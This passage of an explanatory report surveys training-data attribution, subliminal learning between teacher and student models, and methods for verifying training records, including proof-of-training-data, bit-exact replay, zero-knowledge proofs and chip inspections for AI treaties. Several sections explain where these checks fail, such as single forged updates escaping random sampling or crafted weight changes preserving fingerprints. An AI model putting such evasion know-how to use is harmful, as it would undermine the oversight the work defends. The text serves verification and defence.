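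The numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, growth of 0.4% per step multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, whereas the largest 32-bit number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the blocks had no usable score. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth, every block got a score, but the scores' correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, indistinguishable from chance.

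The method worked very well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tested it on a model with 152 million weights, using four windows of 100 steps each, from before the model could solve any of the test problems to when it could solve most of them. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99, while a simple comparison of gradients at one checkpoint gave correlations near zero on the same tests. With a good record, it is therefore possible to identify which data mattered during a particular hundred steps of training. Nobody has shown that this works for the whole pretraining of a language model.

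### One run or the average run

Lee and colleagues also computed scores for the same blocks in runs with other seeds, batch sizes or training methods. Correlations between the rankings from different runs were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block that was very helpful in one run was hardly more likely than any other to be helpful in another. The scores correctly predicted the effects of removing data in their own run, but those effects depended on the circumstances of that run.

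A claim that a document is responsible for a behaviour can be about one training run or about runs in general. A developer who wants to fix an existing model may care only about the run that produced it. Someone who says a document is dangerous to train on is making the general claim, and testing it directly can take an enormous number of runs.

Suppose that removing a document raises the loss on some test text by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With N runs that include the document and N that don't, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.01 × √(2/N). For a difference of 0.001 to equal two standard errors, N must be 800, or 1,600 runs in all. Even then, the measured difference would fall below two standard errors about half the time. Raising the probability of a clear result to 80% takes about 1,600 runs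 of each kind.

Using the same seeds in both groups would help if each pair of runs stayed close together apart from the effect of the document. But small differences can grow, as Baluta's rounding errors did, and then pairing the runs helps little.

Because of this randomness, training on the same dataset can produce many possible models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define an example's influence as the change in the whole distribution of results when that example is removed from the training data. In a small prediction task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, which would not have shown up in a comparison of averages.

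This view also supports a partial defence of influence functions. Critics had noted that they often fail to predict the effect of retraining a network without one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", because a single rerun gives very little information about a tiny shift in a wide distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of tracing an example's effect through a long training run, except in directions where the loss is flat. In a small experiment on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9. It remains uncertain how well the defence applies to language models, because the experiments used small networks and language model training usually stops long before the proof's conditions would hold.

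Larger groups of data are easier to study. If removing a group changes the loss by 0.01 instead of 0.001, the same calculation requires 8 runs of each kind instead of 800. Lee and colleagues did something similar with the four types of arithmetic text in their data. Starting from a checkpoint where the larger model was just beginning to solve the test problems, they continued training without one of the types, using three seeds each time. These are the average numbers of correct answers to the 200 test problems:

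| Data removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Step-by-step worked examples | 0 |
| Separate arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

The model needed the worked examples to learn the task in this set-up, perhaps partly because they had the same format as the test. The result therefore doesn't distinguish learning to calculate from learning how to write the answer.

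### When the data don't mention the behaviour

In all the examples so far, a person might be able to find the responsible data by reading it, but in at least some cases of subliminal learning they could not. Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the set-up. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

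The teacher and the student normally start as the same model, and Tang and colleagues' reruns of Pythia-160M illustrate how much the transfer depends on this shared origin. A toy example shows why it might. Suppose a single weight w determines both the numbers a model writes, which equal w, and its preference for cats, which equals 2w. The teacher and the student both start at w = 0. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves its weight to 1, so it now writes 1s. A student trained on those 1s also ends up at w = 1 and acquires the same preference. If the student's preference for cats depended on a different weight, training on the same numbers would not change it.

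A search of the student's data for cats would find nothing. A search of its earlier pretraining data would find plenty of texts about cats, but the model learned from those before its preference changed. The new preference also doesn't necessarily show what the teacher preferred. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

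Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In one experiment, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 9% of the time before training and up to 50% afterwards. When they left out the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the numbers in training, the figure was only about 13%. The effect's strength also depended on how many weights LoRA added, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

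One paper concludes that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This may be too general, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models whose fine-tuning method is not public. But the paper's experiments show that training on the same list of numbers can change a model's preference under one training setting and not under another, so the data alone can't explain the change.

Attribution based on gradients doesn't depend on what a text is about, so it might succeed where reading fails. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models with one to seven billion weights, using three animals for each model. They scored the number lists with three methods that needed no record of the training steps, then fine-tuned new students on the highest- or lowest-scoring lists. They repeated each set-up with ten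 seeds.

For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the best method, EK-FAC, worked well. Training on the highest-scoring 30% of lists had the full effect, as did training on only the top 10% of individual tokens. Training on low-scoring lists made the student less likely to name dogs than before fine-tuning. EK-FAC separated the data much less clearly for elephants. For the Olmo model, every method of scoring whole lists was close to useless for two of the three animals. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

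Picking out the tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have disagreed usually worked better. These tokens made up about 10% of the data. But this method requires having those other teachers, or at least knowledge of what kind of preference to look for. Someone who finds an odd behaviour in a finished model and has no idea where it came from would have neither.

### How strong a claim of responsibility can be

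The strength of a claim depends on what the examiner has and on whether retraining has confirmed it:

| Evidence | What the examiner needs besides the weights | Strongest reasonable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | The training data | The document resembles the output |
| Influence functions, gradient comparison | The training data | The finished model may be sensitive to the document |
| Scores that depend on when the model saw the data | Data order, settings and gradients or checkpoints from the run | Using the document at that step probably had this kind of effect |
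| Replay | A nearly complete training record | This model's loss would have changed by about this much |
| Repeated retraining | The data, the training method and a great deal of computation | Training on these data tends to produce the behaviour |

The best argument for relying on attribution is that its predictions can be tested. An examiner who suspects certain data can remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and others traced toxic language in a version of Pythia-160M trained on a billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

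Retraining showed that the attribution scores had identified the wrong data, because they did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words or from rare tokens in harmless text. Coalson and others corrected for this and suppressed about 2% of the tokens during pretraining. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level without much harm to the model's fluency, so the corrected scores had found much of the real cause. The correction worked in models with up to a billion weights.

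The main argument against relying on leave-one-out effects is that even a correct one may be a poor measure of responsibility. If a thousand pages repeat the same false claim about a drug, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page gets a score near zero although together they caused the error. Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of removing a group can be very different from the sum of its members' effects. And where training is highly sensitive to small changes, a page can have a large effect in one run just because almost any change at that moment would have altered the result.

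A developer can reasonably use attribution to choose what data to remove before the next training run, since retraining will show whether the choice was right. It is harder to justify using attribution to blame the author of a training document for a model's behaviour. The evidence is strongest when removing a whole category of data changes the behaviour in several retrained models. Showing that one web page caused one wrong answer would require at least an accurate replay of that training run, and even then the page might not have the same effect on another model.

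## What does a record kept during training add to the weights?

The replay methods for data attribution assume that the training record is genuine. If it is, an examiner can test a claimed history one step at a time instead of looking for faint traces of it in the finished model. But the record usually comes from the developer under suspicion, so much of the research on training records has gone into making false ones hard to produce or easy to detect.

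### Logging a run and repeating parts of it

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021, partly to settle disputes over model ownership. If a thief copies a model and claims to have trained it, the real owner can present a training record, while the thief has only the final weights. An examiner checks the record by rerunning the training between some pairs of successive checkpoints. The owner trains as usual but has to save more during training.

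Jia and colleagues count a forgery as a success only if it takes less computation than honest training, and they argue that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much. Other researchers later produced false records that passed loose versions of the check. Computation is also the wrong standard for a dispute over data, because a developer accused of training on pirated books has already done the training, has all the true checkpoints, and only wants to misstate what was in the batches.

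### Fixing the data before training starts

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter standard, called proof-of-training-data. A proof must hold against anyone with a feasible amount of computing power, including a developer who uses more of it to forge the record than to train the model. The developer gives the examiner the full training record and the code. The examiner must then establish that training on these data leads from each checkpoint to the next, and that the developer couldn't have found another dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

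To rule out other datasets, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a seed, s, that the developer computes from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number. The developer picks r, so several runs can use the same data with different seeds. A public procedure turns the seed s into starting weights and a shuffled order for the examples. Changing one comma in one document changes s, the starting weights and the whole order.

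The seed therefore commits the developer to one dataset before the first update. This defeats the kind of substitution that Thudi and colleagues studied, which starts from the recorded checkpoints. The earlier model that predicts wx shows why timing matters. At w = 1, the examples x = 2, y = 0 and x = 4, y = 3 both have a gradient of 4, but at w = 1.1 their gradients are 4.4 and 5.6. The developer doesn't know until after the run that w was 1 when the first example came up, so they can't tell beforehand that the second could replace it. If they named the second example afterwards, the seed would change, and the recorded checkpoints would no longer fit the order that the new seed produces.

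Timing makes no difference for datasets such as {1, 3} and {2, 2}, which have the same average gradient at every weight. Choi and colleagues know of no method for constructing data like this for large networks, though near-copies of a document have nearly the same gradients. A commitment also can't show that the developer used only the committed data, so the examiner has to check the training steps.

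### Checking for short-lived memories

Repeating a training step takes as much computation as the original did, so Choi and colleagues first apply a cheaper test to every segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. It uses the brief memory that a model has of text it has just seen, like the dip in loss after Jing Huang inserted a passage into the training of OLMo 2 7B. They define the memorisation of an example d at weights w as

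M(d, w) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

The developer sets aside the held-out examples and doesn't train on them. Suppose their average loss stays at 3.0, while the loss on d falls from 2.9 before a segment to 2.6 after it. Memorisation, the difference between the two losses, has then risen from 0.1 to 0.4, which suggests that the model trained on d in that segment.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. On average, memorisation of the data in each segment between checkpoints was highest at the checkpoint straight after that segment. They saw the same pattern in Pythia models, more clearly in the one with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million. The examiner only has to run the model on about 1% of the data, so the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as training.

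The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The examiner measures how much memorisation of each held-out example changed over the segment, and finds the level that 10% of these changes fall below. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If 5% of all the claimed examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most half of the claimed data. In tests with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment missing, this method consistently distinguished complete segments from incomplete ones.

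The memorisation test can't detect extra data, because the examiner doesn't know which examples to try. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment of a run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but repeating the segment exposed both additions. To allow for reproduction error, they divided the distance between the recorded and recomputed checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved in the original and repeated segments. If a weight goes from 1 to 2 in the original and from 1 to 2.1 in the repeat, the result is 0.1/1.05, or about 0.095. The examiner sets the largest acceptable value by repeating segments that were reported honestly.

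Choi and colleagues present these tests as heuristics and don't prove that they catch every false record. The tests can miss modest additions in a few segments, so they can't establish whether a model was trained on a particular copyrighted book or someone planted a hidden trigger. Memorisation seems to weaken near the end of training, as the learning rate falls. The examiner also needs the developer's confidential data, weights and code, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

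Computing the seed also requires the data to exist before training on them begins. A developer who collects data in instalments can compute a new seed for each, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, which it makes during training. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the protocol would leave a significant part of a current language model's history unchecked.

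### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments in a record is false and the examiner checks k segments at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments were altered, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That chance hardly depends on the length of the run, so the examiner repeats 3% of the training for a record of 10,000 segments but only 0.03% for a record of a million.

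Sampling works much less well when the developer has altered only one segment. If the record has 10,000 segments, an examiner who checks 300 of them has only a 3% chance of finding the altered one. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking 9,500. Even if a document appears in 20 epochs and affects 20 segments, the chance of finding at least one of them with 300 checks is only about 46%.

The formula also assumes that the examiner will recognise a false segment when they repeat it. If reproduction error hides half of the false segments, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%. The chance could be much lower for the single replaced documents that were hardest to detect in Suliman and colleagues' experiments.

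The developer must also commit to the entire record before learning which segments the examiner will check. Otherwise, the developer could correct only those segments. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes this rule in a design for monitoring AI hardware.

Shorter segments take less computation to check but require more checkpoints. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, so repeating one took over 5% of the run's total computation. Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer repeats a segment chosen by the examiner and saves checkpoints at closer intervals. The examiner then picks one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints.

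### Replaying a run bit for bit

A tolerance would be unnecessary if every chip gave exactly the same result. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that every chip would do so. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 updates and a fingerprint of every update.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes all chips add numbers in the same order and removes smaller differences between them. When a chip computes a × b + c, it can round only the final result or also round after the multiplication. RepOps always rounds both times. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps makes other chips do the same. RepOps computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and the order of the data doesn't depend on how many chips share the work.

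Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 updates, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days. An examiner can replay any update on a single machine, such as an ordinary PC or an Apple computer, by doing in sequence what the 48 chips did at once. The result must match the published fingerprint in every bit. This makes Baluta's zero-tolerance standard, which seemed to require the developer's own type of chip, practical on a range of hardware. If even one document in a replayed step had been replaced, the result would not match unless the replacement gave exactly the same update as the original.

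One examiner could not easily replay the whole run. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight H100s, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes per update and about 2.4 years for the whole run. An examiner may also have to replay up to 99 updates to reach one between two published checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint after every update would have avoided this extra work, but it would have taken 1.3 petabytes, compared with about 13 terabytes for the published checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, including the optimizer's running averages. Gensyn's solution is to have many independent examiners replay a few updates each. Until they have covered the whole run, there may be a false update among those nobody has replayed.

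The main disadvantage is speed. On 48 chips, the reproducible software trained about 5 times more slowly than ordinary PyTorch, or 6.7 times with the fingerprints included. It would have been even slower if Gensyn had not used 8-bit numbers for most of the calculations. Partly because of the expense, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. RepOps is also proprietary, so examiners rely on software from the company whose work they are checking, unless someone else writes a library with the same rounding rules.

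### Checking during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a program that checks a training run as it happens. For every update, the program records fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and running averages before and after the update. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can change or reorder the entries later. After the entry is recorded, a random draw decides whether the program will repeat the update and compare the results, so the developer can't behave honestly only on the updates that will be checked.

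Fingerprinting billions of weights at every update would normally be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply the weights by fixed random numbers and record a much smaller set of sums. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the program might record 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Changing either weight alone changes the sum, so a change that keeps the sum the same has to alter both. In a large network, a hidden change would have to alter many weights, which gives the random checks a better chance of catching it.

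Tests of the system covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In runs spread over two processors with 1% of updates repeated, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The examiner needs only an ordinary processor to read through the certificate, not a graphics chip.

The system was nearly certain to detect false data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant hidden behaviour in a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run, so it affected many updates. Repeating 1% of updates gives a 95% chance of checking at least one affected update if there are 300, but only about a 10% chance if there are ten.

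The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. If a change to the weights is chosen to leave the recorded sums intact, the guaranteed chance of detection depends on how many weights differ. When 1,000 of 100 million differ, it is only one in ten million per update. Liu and Sharma used a computer to search for such changes, and the system detected every attempt they report, but a better search might find changes that it misses.

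The certificate can also help with disputes over particular texts. The program fingerprints every run of tokens of a certain length in the training data. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on a benchmark's test questions can fingerprint the questions and look for matches, even if the developer keeps the data secret. Finding no match is evidence that the developer didn't use that exact wording, but a paraphrase or a different spelling would have different fingerprints.

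This depends on the checking program, which runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't read its secret keys, alter it or imitate it. They describe one layer of protection, against changes to the surrounding Python software, as "best-effort". The program could instead produce a cryptographic proof of its own work, but that would be slower. An examiner of Open-1B doesn't need to trust any program on Gensyn's machines, because the examiner runs the replay on their own.

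### Imitating the developer's chip

Both of these systems require the developer to train differently or install extra software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training unchanged and makes the examiner's computer imitate the developer's chip. It concentrates on matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training. Nvidia's chips do this multiplication in circuits called Tensor Cores, and Nvidia hasn't fully documented how they round.

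Badash and colleagues worked out the rounding rules by giving the circuits chosen numbers. In one test, two products cancel exactly and a third is tiny. If the tiny one is missing from the total, the circuit must have dropped it while adding. Repeating the test with slightly different values shows how many binary digits the circuit keeps. For 16-bit inputs, Nvidia's Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight, keeping 24 binary digits. The newer Hopper chips add all 16 products at once and keep 25 digits. Both cut off further digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. These details can matter, since the same four-number multiplication gives 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S.

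An ordinary processor following these rules matched the chips bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered three generations of Nvidia chips and three number formats, including bfloat16. An examiner who knows which chip the developer used can therefore reproduce at least its matrix multiplications without having that chip.

However, the imitation is slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, one update of Pythia-160M amounts to about 15,000 such multiplications, which would take over a week. Badash and colleagues argue that an examiner needs to reproduce a computation only once, and that a version for graphics chips should be faster. They haven't yet built the method into a complete model. It doesn't reproduce attention layers or the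 way many chips combine their results, and it works only for the Nvidia chips they studied.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

All the methods described so far give a person or program access to the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training, like the proofs zkUnlearner uses for deletions, would make this unnecessary. It would show that the prescribed steps lead from the committed data to the committed weights, and the examiner would not have to repeat those steps.

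Some long calculations can be checked without repeating them, and Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple case in 1979. Suppose someone multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and gets rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The examiner picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them as weights to add the columns of the claimed answer, which gives 19 + 2·22 = 63 and 43 + 2·50 = 143. Adding the columns of the second matrix with the same weights gives 17 and 23, and multiplying the first matrix by these also gives 63 and 143. If the last entry of the claimed answer had been 51, its second sum would have been 145 instead of 143, revealing the error. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this check takes over 1,000 times fewer multiplications than the full calculation. Some choices of random numbers can miss an error, but this is extremely unlikely if the examiner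 draws them from a large enough range.

Zero-knowledge proofs build on related random checks and mask the values that they would otherwise reveal. The examiner's work is small, but the developer's is enormous, because the proof has to express every operation in the training step as equations between whole numbers. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, who defined the problem formally, noted that general-purpose methods are far too slow for it. Researchers have since developed specialised ones. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give the time for a system called Kaizen as well as for their own, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports on fine-tuning with a small set of added weights, as in LoRA:

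| What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | A language model with a small set of added weights | 17 to 31 seconds |
| The loss of a finished model on a chosen text | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| The loss of a finished model on a chosen text | A language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

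Proving all 143,000 updates in Pythia-160M's training would take about four years at 15 minutes per step, even if each step were no harder to prove than one for VGG-11. Proving a fine-tuning run takes less time, about two days for 10,000 steps at 17 seconds each. The final proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is only 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second.

The last two rows are weaker evidence about training than they appear. Liang and colleagues' method proves that a committed model has a certain loss on texts that the examiner picks after the commitment. It doesn't cover any training steps, so its speed doesn't depend on the length of the run. The times cover only the main operations, and the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. The method could still help with the weights-only tests, because a developer could prove the loss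 on a disputed passage without releasing the weights.

Another way to save computation is to prove only some of the training steps. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an early system, VeriML, in which the developer commits to the intermediate weights and later proves a random selection of updates. Because the proofs cover only a sample, a single false update would probably go undetected.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the finished model is to an optimum instead of on the path that training took. In the one-weight model, the developer would only have to prove that the gradients for the targets 1 and 3 cancel at w = 2. This is much less work, but the proof would also succeed with the targets 2 and 2, so it shows that the weights fit the data, not that the developer trained on that data. The method is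 harder to apply to deep networks because their training usually stops short of an optimum.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that full proofs can be practical for the largest models, but Liu and Sharma describe their proposal as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. If such proofs did become practical, a developer could answer many questions about secret data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request other calculations, each with a proof that the developer did it correctly. A newspaper could in principle ask how many of its articles are in the dataset and get a reliable answer without seeing the other texts.

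### What a valid record leaves open

If an examiner replays every step of a run and every fingerprint matches, then the recorded steps lead from the recorded starting weights to the final ones. But the starting weights may not have been new. As Choi and colleagues point out, a developer could record the finished model as its own starting point. Less obviously, a developer could start from another company's model and claim its weights were drawn at random.

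The examiner can exclude this by generating the starting weights independently. The starting weights are derived from the data in Choi and colleagues' protocol, and from the published seed, 42, in Open-1B. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights because they also want to cover fine-tuning, which legitimately begins with an existing model. A complete history of a fine-tuned model also requires valid records for its parent and for any model from which the parent was derived. Where those records are missing, lineage tests on the weights may be the only evidence.

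A record can also be valid when the training data is harmful. In the experiments on subliminal learning, for example, a valid record would contain only harmless-looking lists of numbers. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model. Two-thirds of the roughly 450 billion tokens in Open-1B's dataset come from a general collection of web pages, and Gensyn relied mostly on filtering that its sources' publishers had already done. The record also doesn't show who wrote a text, whether the developer had the right to use it, or whether another model generated it.

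A training record does not show which model a company's customers are using. Someone who can download the weights can compare their fingerprint with the last one in the record, but someone who can only send prompts needs a proof that the answers come from the weights with that fingerprint. Such proofs exist, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats them as a separate class from proofs of training. Even then, the company could have secretly trained a second model without changing the record of the first.

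## What could a treaty on training runs verify?

A secret second model would matter most under a treaty. If governments agreed to limit how developers train powerful AI models, a valid record of one training run would be of little use unless inspectors also knew there were no other runs. The party hiding a run might also be a government, with far more skill and money than a company in a copyright case.

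Such a treaty might cap the computation that goes into any one model. It might forbid certain training data, such as instructions for making pathogens, or require a safety step before anyone uses the model. It would probably also forbid undeclared training runs, because a developer could otherwise evade the other rules by keeping quiet. The table shows what inspectors could learn about each rule:

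| Rule | From the final weights | From a training record | From outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation | The number of weights, but not the number of training tokens | The total for the recorded run | The most that the monitored chips could have done |
| Ban on certain data | Sometimes proof of use, never proof of non-use | The declared data, which inspectors can search | Signs that a run used more data than declared |
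| Required safety step | How the model behaves now | Whether the developer carried out the step | Whether the model in use is the one in the record |
| Ban on undeclared runs | Nothing, unless the secret model turns up | Nothing about other runs | Chips, power or staff that declared work doesn't explain |

A ban on training with certain data is hard to enforce because adding the data takes so little computation. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a model of 10¹¹ weights on a billion extra tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, could do that in a week. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers ways to monitor thousands of chips working for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who wrote it, think inspectors could check that 90% of a large model's training data obeys a rule, but not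 necessarily all of it.

Searching the declared data has limits too. If inspectors find nothing forbidden in a random million passages, they can be 95% confident that no more than about three passages in a million are forbidden. A dataset of 10¹³ tokens could still contain about 30 million forbidden tokens. Inspectors could run a filter over the whole dataset instead, but a filter can miss data that looks harmless, such as the number lists in the experiments on subliminal learning.

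A required safety step is easier to verify, because the developer has to show that something happened rather than that it didn't. A valid record of the step is enough. The weights are a poor substitute for that record, because if a model readily helps with a cyberattack, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether the developer skipped the safety training, did it badly, or did it well and then reversed it with a short extra run. Inspectors would also have to check that the model in use has the same fingerprint as the last checkpoint in the record.

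### Two runs with the same file size

Suppose that two developers each train a model with 10¹¹ weights, one on 10¹³ tokens and the other on 2 × 10¹⁴. The computation is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Both files take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but one run falls below both of the thresholds that governments have written into rules, and the other exceeds both. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at about 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné and colleagues point out that both rules relied on developers' own reports.

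The second model would probably predict text better than the first. But better data or a better training method could have the same effect, so an inspector couldn't confidently estimate the number of training operations from a model's quality.

An inspector with a genuine training record can calculate a run's total computation from the size of the network, the size of the batches and the number of updates. Data forging is less of a problem for this calculation than in disputes over single documents. A substitute batch of the same size takes the same number of operations as the true one, so replacing the data doesn't make a run look smaller. To do that, the developer would have to leave out updates, and the remaining ones would then not lead from one checkpoint to the next.

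A developer could still report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) would prevent this by requiring starting weights to be generated from a seed, and Choi and colleagues later required the same. A treaty would also have to say whether the computation used to train a fine-tuned model's parent counts toward that model's total. Lineage tests could help expose an undeclared parent.

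### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit's paper, whose title refers to a language model from 2022, describes how governments could check the records against the chips. It has been the starting point for much of the later work. The scheme works as follows:

1. Built-in software on each chip interrupts its work at random moments, about once every ten days. It copies the model weights in the chip's memory and stores a fingerprint of them. The moments have to be random, or the owner could swap in other weights just beforehand.
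2. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the servers to a neutral site.
3. For every fingerprint, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them. Both sides test the record by re-execution on a computer cluster that they trust and that has no outside connection.
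4. Governments keep a register of chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which chips to sample. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the necessary kind.

A large model is spread over many chips, so each fingerprint covers only a piece of it. An inspector could learn almost nothing about the run from that piece alone. But the developer has to supply a training history that fits the piece, so the inspector only needs to test that history, not recover it from the weights.

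The number of inspections depends mainly on what share of the chips took part in the forbidden run. Suppose that a run uses k of a country's C chips for a year. Each chip saves f snapshots per day on average, and an inspection covers the last m days. One random inspection finds evidence with probability

q = (k/C) · (1 − e^(−fm))

and the number of inspections needed over the year for a probability p of catching the run is

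n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With a snapshot every ten days and inspections that cover 30 days, about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one. For a 90% chance of detection, the two example runs require these numbers of inspections, assuming H100s at full speed:

| Run | Chips used for a year | Inspections if the country has 100,000 chips | Inspections if it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
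| 6 × 10²⁴ operations | 190 | 1,270 | 127,000 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | 3,800 | 63 | 6,400 |

The true numbers would be higher, because a snapshot taken before the run passed the cap can't show a violation. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the cap.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

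The estimate assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record. Shavit left this problem open, and Choi and colleagues worked on it with their proof-of-training-data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, still rates proofs of training as needing research and development.

Many chips already in use lack the security features that the logging requires. The same chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish it from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt.

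### Later designs

Later proposals still involve testing records but rely less on the chips' own logs. Baker and colleagues, at the research institute RAND and elsewhere, combine six kinds of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys the options. The institute published *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* in June 2026. Peigné and colleagues' proposal for zero-knowledge proofs appeared in the same month.

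| Design | What it takes from training records | What it takes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A full record for every snapshot that inspectors find | Chip logs, inspections, a chip register |
| Baker and colleagues | Declared runs, which inspectors partly re-execute | Chip security features, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence services |
| Scher and Thiergart | Registers of each chip's work, partly re-executed | Inspections, cameras, limits on connections between chips |
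| *A system overview* | Stored data from which inspectors can recompute the network traffic | Network taps, separate computers for each side, guards |
| Peigné and colleagues | Commitments to the data, the starting weights and intermediate results | Network taps |

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the developer did the declared work, whether that work obeys the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance for that question. Training records help with the first two questions but hardly at all with the last.

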